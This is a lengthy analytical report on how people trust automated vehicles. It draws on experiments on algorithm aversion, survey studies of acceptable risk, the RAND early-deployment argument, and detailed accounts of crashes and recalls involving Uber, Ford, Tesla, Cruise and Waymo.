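Later work doesn't support a general aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked people to estimate quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did. These results are compatible with the earlier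 ones, since these participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail.

People sometimes follow a machine even after seeing it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. When people have little time and no obvious alternative, they may rely on a machine they would avoid in a calmer situation.

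Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found a way to reduce the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people used an imperfect model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and allowing larger adjustments made little further difference. A robotaxi passenger who can ask for a gentler ride or tell the car to pull over might accept it more readily for the same reason. Giving people this control raises use without improving the machine, which is good if they were using it too little.

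### Raising trust and calibrating it

Designers have tried to repair or adjust trust with explanations, displays of uncertainty, apologies and training. To tell whether a remedy improves calibration, researchers need to test it with a machine that is sometimes worth relying on and sometimes not.

Suppose drivers leave the automation on in 80% of the situations it can handle and 50% of those it can't. A friendly voice that raises these figures to 95% and 65% increases reliance, but the drivers are no better at telling the situations apart, and they now rely on the car more often when it will fail. A warning light that leaves the first figure at 80% and cuts the second to 20% improves calibration while reducing overall reliance. The voice would look better in a study that measured only average trust.

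Explanations, like the voice, can raise trust even when that trust is unwarranted. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) gave people an automated aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. After seeing it make mistakes, people distrusted even a reliable aid. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, people trusted and relied on it more, including when they shouldn't have. An explanation seems to help calibration only if it lets people predict the next failure. Telling the commuter that glare from white lorries can confuse the sensors could help, because she can then look out for white lorries. She couldn't predict a failure from being told only that the image software sometimes makes errors.

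Displaying uncertainty has had better results. In a simulator study by Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013), some drivers saw a continuous display of the car's confidence level for driving in snow. They trusted the car less and looked at the road less than drivers without the display, but took over faster when needed. That combination suits a Level 3 car, whose driver may look away, but it could be dangerous in a Level 2 car, because the display can't warn of a hazard the system doesn't recognise.

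Apologies mainly affect how people feel about the machine. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes and then apologise, explain, promise to do better or deny responsibility. Denial worked worst, and none of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. This may be a good thing, because an apology is not evidence that the next attempt will go better. Feng similarly worries that if a car talks pleasantly with its driver after a driving failure, the driver could accept it again before its driving has improved. Feng recommends judging repair by people's later choices about the specific capability that failed, as well as by their immediate reactions. For example, if the car misjudged a merge, researchers should check whether the driver watches the next merge more closely.

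Practice with failures changes what people do more directly than the other remedies. Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Some students experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. A car dealer could offer similar practice in a simulator, where the commuter would see her car fail to detect a stopped van before she relies on it to detect one. She might still stop checking after a year of faultless trips.

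## Experiments on how safe people want automated cars to be

Most people judge driverless cars without having seen one fail or recover. Many want the cars to be significantly safer than a human driver, as 64% did in Cox's survey. Psychologists have tried to find out how much safer people want them to be, and why people would ask more of a machine than of a taxi driver.

### The risk people accept from a person and from a machine

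Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group judged the risks of human-driven traffic and another those of self-driving traffic. Participants read a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether each was impossible, hard or easy to accept, or fully acceptable. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. They didn't ask anyone how many times safer a car should be. Liu, Wang and Vincent describe this method in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*.

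In each group, acceptance fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the risk, so the researchers could work out what risk a given share of people would accept. Half of the first group accepted about 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers. Half of the second group accepted only 0.5 from self-driving cars, so the cars would have to be about four times as safe. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. They averaged the ratio over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%:

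| How many times safer the self-driving car must be | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The usual summary, that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe, is about deaths.

The absolute answers are hard to take literally. China had about 188 road deaths per million people a year, roughly 90 times the risk that half of the human-driving group accepted, yet people there ride in cars every day. The ratio would still be meaningful if both groups understated the risk they would tolerate by the same factor, but we can't tell from the survey whether they did. The samples also weren't representative, because interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls.

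Liu, Wang and Vincent also ran a more direct test on young South Koreans. Those who imagined riding with an average taxi driver rated their willingness at about 6.0 out of 10. Willingness was 4.6 for a self-driving taxi with the same safety record and 5.6 for one five times as safe, which was not significantly different from the taxi driver's score. The researchers took this as support for their ratio. But they didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so the result doesn't show that people need self-driving taxis to be five times as safe. People also still felt more fear about the safer car than about the human driver (5.4 against 3.5).

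### Comparing the car with one's own driving

In the first study of *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative sample how much safer than the average driver a ride-share car would have to be for them to ride in it. Respondents answered with a slider, on which 50% meant half as many accidents and 100% meant none. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a car driven by a person. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

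The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People were much less likely to accept a self-driving car with a given level of safety if they thought their own driving was safer than that.

That question is flawed because most drivers can have fewer accidents than average if a few dangerous drivers cause a large share of them. A second study therefore asked 896 Americans to rank themselves among all drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

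Shariff and colleagues tested whether overconfidence causes the high demands by having half of 1,925 online workers first read that people tend to overrate themselves. That half rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also asked less of human drivers, but what they asked of automated cars did not differ significantly from what the other half asked. Overall, participants wanted an automated car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human ride-share driver to be safer than 68%. Overconfidence therefore helps predict who will make high demands, but it probably isn't the main reason people demand more from a machine.

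Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. This exceeds the injury thresholds people stated in both China and South Korea. Yet most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, so either they don't know or believe Waymo's record, or something other than a safety threshold decides whether they are comfortable.

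### Blame after a crash

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), found that when a person and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less, although one might expect people who demand more of machines to blame them more. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. It had a main driver and a standby driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes, and each could be a person or a machine. Participants then rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

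In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in. Both had then made a mistake, and in the first study the person's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's. A machine as main driver scored 57 with a person on standby and 68 with another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases.

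The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Awad and colleagues showed realistic newspaper articles to 2,000 people from a nationally representative sample, the gap shrank to 2.6 points. A difference that small seems unlikely to decide many cases by itself, though the researchers worry that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers.

Other studies find that people judge machines more harshly. Liu, Du and Xu (2019), cited by Liu, Wang and Vincent, found that people considered a crash more severe and less acceptable if it involved a self-driving car rather than a conventional one. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that seemed harder for the machine.

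These findings are compatible because the studies with harsher results compare a crash by a machine with a similar crash by a person, while Awad and colleagues' main result concerns two drivers in the same car. Their participants were also harder on a machine when no human shared the blame. In stories where the driver or drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, a fully automated car scored 76, and an automated car with a human supervisor scored 60.

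So people may judge a robotaxi more harshly than a Level 2 system for the same mistake, which could contribute to overtrust in driver assistance. If the commuter reads about a fatal crash and concludes only that the driver was careless, she learns nothing about what her own car might miss.

### Six explanations for undertrust

Belief in one's own skill is a poor explanation for the gap between robotaxis and human taxis, since the passenger isn't driving in either. But for people who would otherwise drive themselves, it can be a good reason to want a car that is safer than the average driver. Suppose that everyone drives the same distance and 10% of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other 90% then crash 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, times as often as the average driver. A car that is 10% safer than average crashes 0.9 times as often as the average driver, or about 60% more often than that 90%. A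 careful driver who knew this would be right to refuse the car, but many more people believe they are such drivers than actually are.

Lack of control may also make people wary of automated cars. Shariff and colleagues cite a review which found that people trust algorithms less when they feel less in control of them, and the experiments with adjustable forecasts support this. But people demand less safety from a taxi driver than from an automated car, even though a taxi passenger can't brake either, but can at least ask the driver to slow down. A well-informed person has a safety reason to want control only if she would use it to reduce the risk. She might still prefer to drive because she enjoys it, but that has nothing to do with whether the car is safe.

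Vivid failures can distort people's sense of how common such failures are. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, but the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car got far more attention than any other. AAA's measure of fear rose that year, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. People also react especially badly when a safety product causes harm. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Companies that advertise driverless cars mainly as a way to save lives may provoke the same reaction.

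Someone who knows a fleet's safety record could still reasonably learn more from a machine's crash than from a person's. A drunk driver hitting a cyclist reveals little about other drivers, but a software fault may be present in every car in the fleet. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that one bad update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, could cause a cluster of severe crashes. Calculations that treat crashes as independent ignore this possibility. Unfamiliar errors are therefore a good reason for some caution, but it is less clear that they explain much of the public's distrust. The threshold studies described cars only by how often they crash, so they can't show whether people care about the kind of error.

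Unclear responsibility is a separate worry. In the blame experiments, people judged the same machine differently depending on who else was supposed to be driving, so an owner can't easily predict whom others will hold responsible. That should concern the commuter, who is answerable for her Level 2 car's mistakes. It matters less to a robotaxi passenger, who mainly needs to know that someone will compensate her if she is hurt. Liability affects safety indirectly, since a company that has to pay for crashes has more reason to prevent them. But the threshold studies didn't vary who would be liable, so they provide no evidence that unclear responsibility lowers trust.

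The last explanation is that people doubt the company's data. Liu, Wang and Vincent told some students in China and South Korea that a taxi driver was as safe as human drivers are on average, and told others the same about a self-driving car. The second group trusted the car about one point less, on a ten-point scale, than the first group trusted the driver. This difference in trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of the car's risk, while fear did not. Fear mattered more for whether the South Korean students were willing to ride.

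These students may have been biased against machines, or they may not have believed the claim, which would have been sensible because the experimenters gave no evidence for it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* also describes a lack of information sharing between the industry and potential regulators. Of the six explanations, this one gives a well-informed person the strongest grounds for distrust, at least towards companies that don't publish their mileage. Those grounds are weaker for Waymo, because insurers' studies broadly agree with its figures.

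### The case for cars that are only slightly safer

If the public wants automated cars to be several times safer than human drivers, regulators could keep the cars off the market until they reach that level. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, argued that waiting would lead to more deaths. They used a RAND model to compare allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

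RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of their scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than people | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| They drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

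Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios and found none in which waiting to introduce automated cars saved more lives in the long term. But Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how fast people adopt the cars or how fast the cars improve, so the user has to supply both. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the work.

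Slightly safer cars do save lives at once, as the argument assumes, but not many. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done 5% of the driving, they would have prevented about 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185 deaths. Even that benefit may not come from the automation. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that is 10% safer than average only because it has automatic emergency braking, and would be safer still if a person drove it.

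Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on the next premise, that the cars improve much faster once many people use them. Kalra and Groves considered rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible, but Waymo's record now makes it look more plausible. Its cars achieved their reduction in injury crashes over less than a ten-thousandth of the miles that Americans drive in one year. The cars needed real streets and paying passengers, and their record doesn't establish how fast a car for sale everywhere would improve. But it suggests that a company can get well past the 10% mark with a small fleet.

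The policy also depends on regulators being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. A fleet with 10% fewer deaths would have an even chance of showing a significant reduction only after driving far enough for human drivers to cause N deaths, where 0.1N = 1.645√N. That gives N ≈ 270, or about 25 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For injury crashes, about 72 million miles would be enough in Waymo's areas. But even there, disagreement about the human benchmark could easily exceed the 10% advantage, since Waymo's adjustment for location alone raised its benchmark by 29%. Kalra herself said that researchers had no accepted way to establish that a car had reached a given level of safety.

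People must also be willing to ride in the cars. Shariff and colleagues doubt that they are, since only 11% of their respondents would accept a car that was 10% safer. But 11% of American adults is more than 25 million people, plenty of customers for the first few years. RAND's early scenario also assumes that most buyers are sceptical at first.

Koopman and Widen object to the moral premise that the policy with fewer total deaths is better, because the total can hide a transfer of risk. They quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The pedestrians are worse off and, unlike the passengers who chose to ride, never consented. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a more extreme case in which automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every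 victim is a child hit at a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light.

The objection shows that a rule about averages isn't enough. In Koopman's example, though, the right response is to fix the cars as quickly as possible, because going back to human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Regulators can accept much of Kalra and Groves's argument and also require that no group of road users becomes less safe, as a 2020 European Commission report on ethics recommended. Waymo appears to meet that requirement for cyclists, who had far fewer injury crashes with its cars than the benchmark predicts.

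Risk can also move from future road users to present ones. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility of allowing automated cars before they were as safe as human drivers, so that they could improve sooner. Some people would then die in crashes that human drivers would have avoided, for the benefit of others decades later. Kalra and Groves's 10% margin is meant to prevent this, but it protects today's pedestrians only if the cars are in fact 10% safer than human drivers, and nobody could confirm that for deaths before the cars were widely sold.

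An early disaster could also undo the benefit. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash against even a relatively safe car might halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. If such a disaster has probability p and would stop automated cars from saving anyone before 2070, and if waiting carries no such risk, then with the figures from RAND's two scenarios, early introduction saves (1 − p) × 1.1 million lives on average. This is more than the 580,000 saved by waiting as long as p is below 47%, so early introduction looks better even with a considerable risk of disaster.

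But the 47% depends on the assumption that waiting delays the cars by twenty years. If a shorter wait would still save a million lives by 2070, a 10% chance of such a disaster would be enough to make waiting the better policy. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. That is sensible, and the threshold should be closer to nearly perfect the faster companies can improve their cars with small fleets.

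## Accidents and what they did to trust

Kalra worried that one disaster could turn the public against automated cars even if they were safer than human drivers. Nothing on that scale has happened, but individual crashes have led to lawsuits, lost permits and, in one case, the end of the business. In the United States the most detailed accounts of such crashes come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It investigates accidents, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't force anyone to make them.

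### Uber in Tempe and Ford's BlueCruise

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was about 110 metres away and could easily have stopped. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

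Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and relied on a test driver to brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone. Police released a dashcam video in which Herzberg seemed to appear suddenly from the dark, and Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Sensor data that the NTSB published later contradicted that impression. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days. In 2019 the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers badly. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

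Unlike the Uber driver, the two Ford owners who failed to watch the road in 2024 were not paid to watch it. Both were driving a Mustang Mach-E at night, at more than 70 mph, with Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system on. On 24 February, one hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, killing its driver. On 3 March, the other hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both their drivers. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

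The driver in San Antonio was probably looking at the navigation screen, and had ignored two alerts shortly before the crash. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk, using her phone and driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. On 31 March 2026 the NTSB concluded that both had relied too much on the automation. It also found that Ford's driver monitoring let glances away from the road go unnoticed. If a monitor times each glance separately and sounds an alarm after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looks down for four seconds and up for one never sets it off, though she looks away from the road 80% of the time.

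The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting BlueCruise run far above the speed limit. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 59 metres to stop from the 45 mph limit and about 122 metres from 72 mph. A driver who looked up 60 to 120 metres away could therefore have stopped in time at 45 mph but would have crashed at 72 mph.

Ford pointed out that the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, which concerned the system's design, not a malfunction. Ford has also said throughout that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system. Drivers who read and understand this have good reason to keep watching the road, but a system that steers by itself for hours at 70 mph gives them the impression that they don't need to.

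According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the NTSB asked Ford to make BlueCruise work only with emergency braking switched on and to limit speeding. It asked NHTSA to require all Level 2 cars to have driver monitors that add up short glances and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it. The NTSB also wants better crash recorders. No federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data in a crash, so manufacturers often can't report properly what their systems were doing.

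### Tesla's recall and the Benavides verdict

The NHTSA investigation that led to Tesla's Autopilot recall in December 2023 found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system. In April 2024, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on the driver left a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In this report's terms, the agency was describing overtrust and holding the design partly responsible.

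NHTSA opened a second inquiry in the same month into whether Tesla's software update was good enough, after updated cars had been in 20 crashes. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who find the alerts annoying are the most likely to turn them off, and they probably need them most.

The best-documented Autopilot crash happened near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, years before the recall. George McGee was driving a Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he believed the car would brake if it detected an obstacle, according to Mint's *Blow to Elon Musk as US court refuses to scrap $243 million*. Researchers rarely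 have such a direct statement of what a driver was relying on, though McGee had a reason to shift some of the blame to the car.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. It argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot should not have been available on that road and that Tesla had misled drivers about what the system could do.

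The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding data. News Anyway's *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company* (2026), which mostly follows the plaintiffs' account, says Tesla denied having the full record of the crash. In 2024 the plaintiffs' experts extracted the data from the car's computer. The record showed that the system had detected the stop sign and the parked car but had not issued a collision warning. Tesla has said it handled the data clumsily but didn't hide it.

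In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which therefore owes about $243 million. Psychologists had worried that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when a human driver also made a mistake, but this jury imposed large damages on Tesla even though it blamed the driver more.

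Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. In July, three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The attorneys general argue that very large punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

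Tesla has since settled other cases instead of facing a jury. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reported at least four such settlements by February 2026. In September Tesla settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the family to pursue claims about Elon Musk's public statements, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The settlement is confidential, so while it may be best for the family, other drivers lose a public account of what the car detected and what the driver expected it to do.

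### The house in Texas

In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car's assistance system had been on, so many people would have suspected it. In July the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) identifies the system as Full Self-Driving, while Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* identifies it as Autopilot.

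NHTSA is also investigating the crash. The finding doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and concluding that the assistance played no part would be just as hasty. A driver might mistake the accelerator for the brake while trying to correct something the car had done. First impressions favoured the machine in Tempe and counted against it in Texas, so anyone who adjusts their trust in the first week after a crash is mostly reacting to whichever account came out first.

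### Cruise and its account to regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the usual response was to pull over, so the car moved again and dragged her about 6 metres before stopping. She survived with serious injuries.

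No one was in the car to rely on it, but regulators were relying on Cruise to tell them what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that when Cruise's staff met with its officials the next day, they showed a video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had wanted to show the video instead of describing what happened, that poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

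On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the same year.

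Cruise could probably have recovered from the crash if it had disclosed the dragging at once. A hit-and-run driver had hit the pedestrian first, and Cruise changed the software within weeks. A crash is evidence about only one behaviour of the car, but regulators get most of their evidence from the company, so a misleading report gives them reason to doubt everything else it has submitted, including mileage, test results and earlier crash reports.

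### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved on.

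Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July, but a fault introduced by the next release couldn't have shown up in those miles. Parents and bus drivers were relying on the cars to follow a rule that learner drivers are taught.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October after a media report of one incident. It reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere, and it was right. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a pupil was still crossing the road, and asked Waymo to stop driving there at the start and end of the school day. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

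Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, reporting 12 police citations and no collisions. By then it had updated all 3,067 cars. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo passed another bus in Austin that was picking up children. This time the car stopped first and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the stop, so the law is evidently hard to enforce on people too, but the Waymo could have stayed stopped without the assistant's answer. A safe design would require stronger evidence to pass a possible school bus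 than to keep waiting.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is somewhat encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

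### The child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the incident in Austin, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off and suffered minor injuries. Waymo informed NHTSA the same day. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

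That is the reference-driver approach from the UN guidance, and if Waymo's figures are right, the car did well by it. NHTSA, however, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings. According to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The quick braking probably spared the child worse injuries, but 17 mph may still have been too fast. A careful parent might have passed that SUV at 10 mph.

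### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off the freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to some cars failing to recognise the roadworks and some giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

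Several of these failures happened in a similar way. Pulling over after a crash, staying out of a bus's way and avoiding a hazard on the freeway are good rules in most situations, but each became dangerous when the software applied it in the wrong situation. Each rule might well have passed a test on its own.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars that entered roadworks in May, said that it sped up despite signs and lights and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Passengers in the back of a driverless car can't brake or steer, so they have to rely on the car completely.

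Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways from 25 June. In autumn its cars entered closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites Waymo's filing, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that on 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

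On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency said the incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The ban remains in place until Waymo shows that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles.

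Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488. The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix when it filed. The second follows a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer told it to, but passing traffic briefly hid the officer, and the car drove off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars to fix this fault on 6 November, about two weeks before the public heard of the recall.

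Waymo told Engadget that such recalls are standard steps as it expands into "more complex driving environments" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). This explanation has some merit, because a company that owns its whole fleet can update every car within weeks, which would be impossible with human drivers. A large number of recalls may therefore mean that the company looks for faults and reports them. But the June recall did not keep the cars out of freeway roadworks, which was its purpose.

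### Mechanisms and rates

A case report can establish how something went wrong, and a single case can refute a claim that a safeguard always works or that a fault is gone. The Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes, for example, show that BlueCruise's monitoring does not always catch an inattentive driver.

To calculate how often a safeguard fails, researchers need to know how many times it was needed. Austin's 19 violations could mean that Waymos are better or worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, depending on how many stopped buses they met. The Waymos passed about one in 500 if they met 10,000 stopped buses, but about one in 26 if they met only 500. Miles driven are a poor substitute for this count because most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped buses before it decided on the recall, but the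 filing gives no figures.

Some incidents are also more likely to be recorded than others. The school bus in the NTSB's report had exterior cameras, some of which record vehicles passing the stop arm. A district without such cameras might have as many violations but no record of them. The NTSB also chooses which crashes to investigate, and it has little reason to study a night when BlueCruise steered a tired driver safely home.

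The absence of injuries in a few incidents isn't very reassuring. Waymo stresses that none of the cars in the closed lanes hit anyone. But if each of the eleven incidents in its filing had independently carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been a 5% chance of no collisions at all. The true risk was probably much lower, because the cars could still detect people and brake, but eleven incidents are too few to confirm that.

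### Opinion before and after a crash

AAA's surveys allow a rough comparison of fear of self-driving cars before and after Herzberg's death. By April 2018, a few weeks after she died, fear had risen to 73% overall and from 49% to 64% among millennials. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had also died in California that March, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two crashes. Some respondents may have become more afraid of driverless cars because of a crash in a car that needed supervision.

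The fear also lasted, with 71% of Americans still afraid in January 2019, whereas trust in the German simulator experiments recovered after one faultless manoeuvre. The difference makes sense because the simulator participants saw the car drive well again right after the malfunction, while most Americans saw news reports of a death and then had no rides in such cars.

AAA's figures show no comparable rise in fear after Cruise's crash. The share of people who were afraid was 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. Cruise's crash was less widely known than Uber's, and fear was already high. Cruise lost trust mainly among the officials who decided whether it could operate, and their trust mattered more to the company than the public's did.

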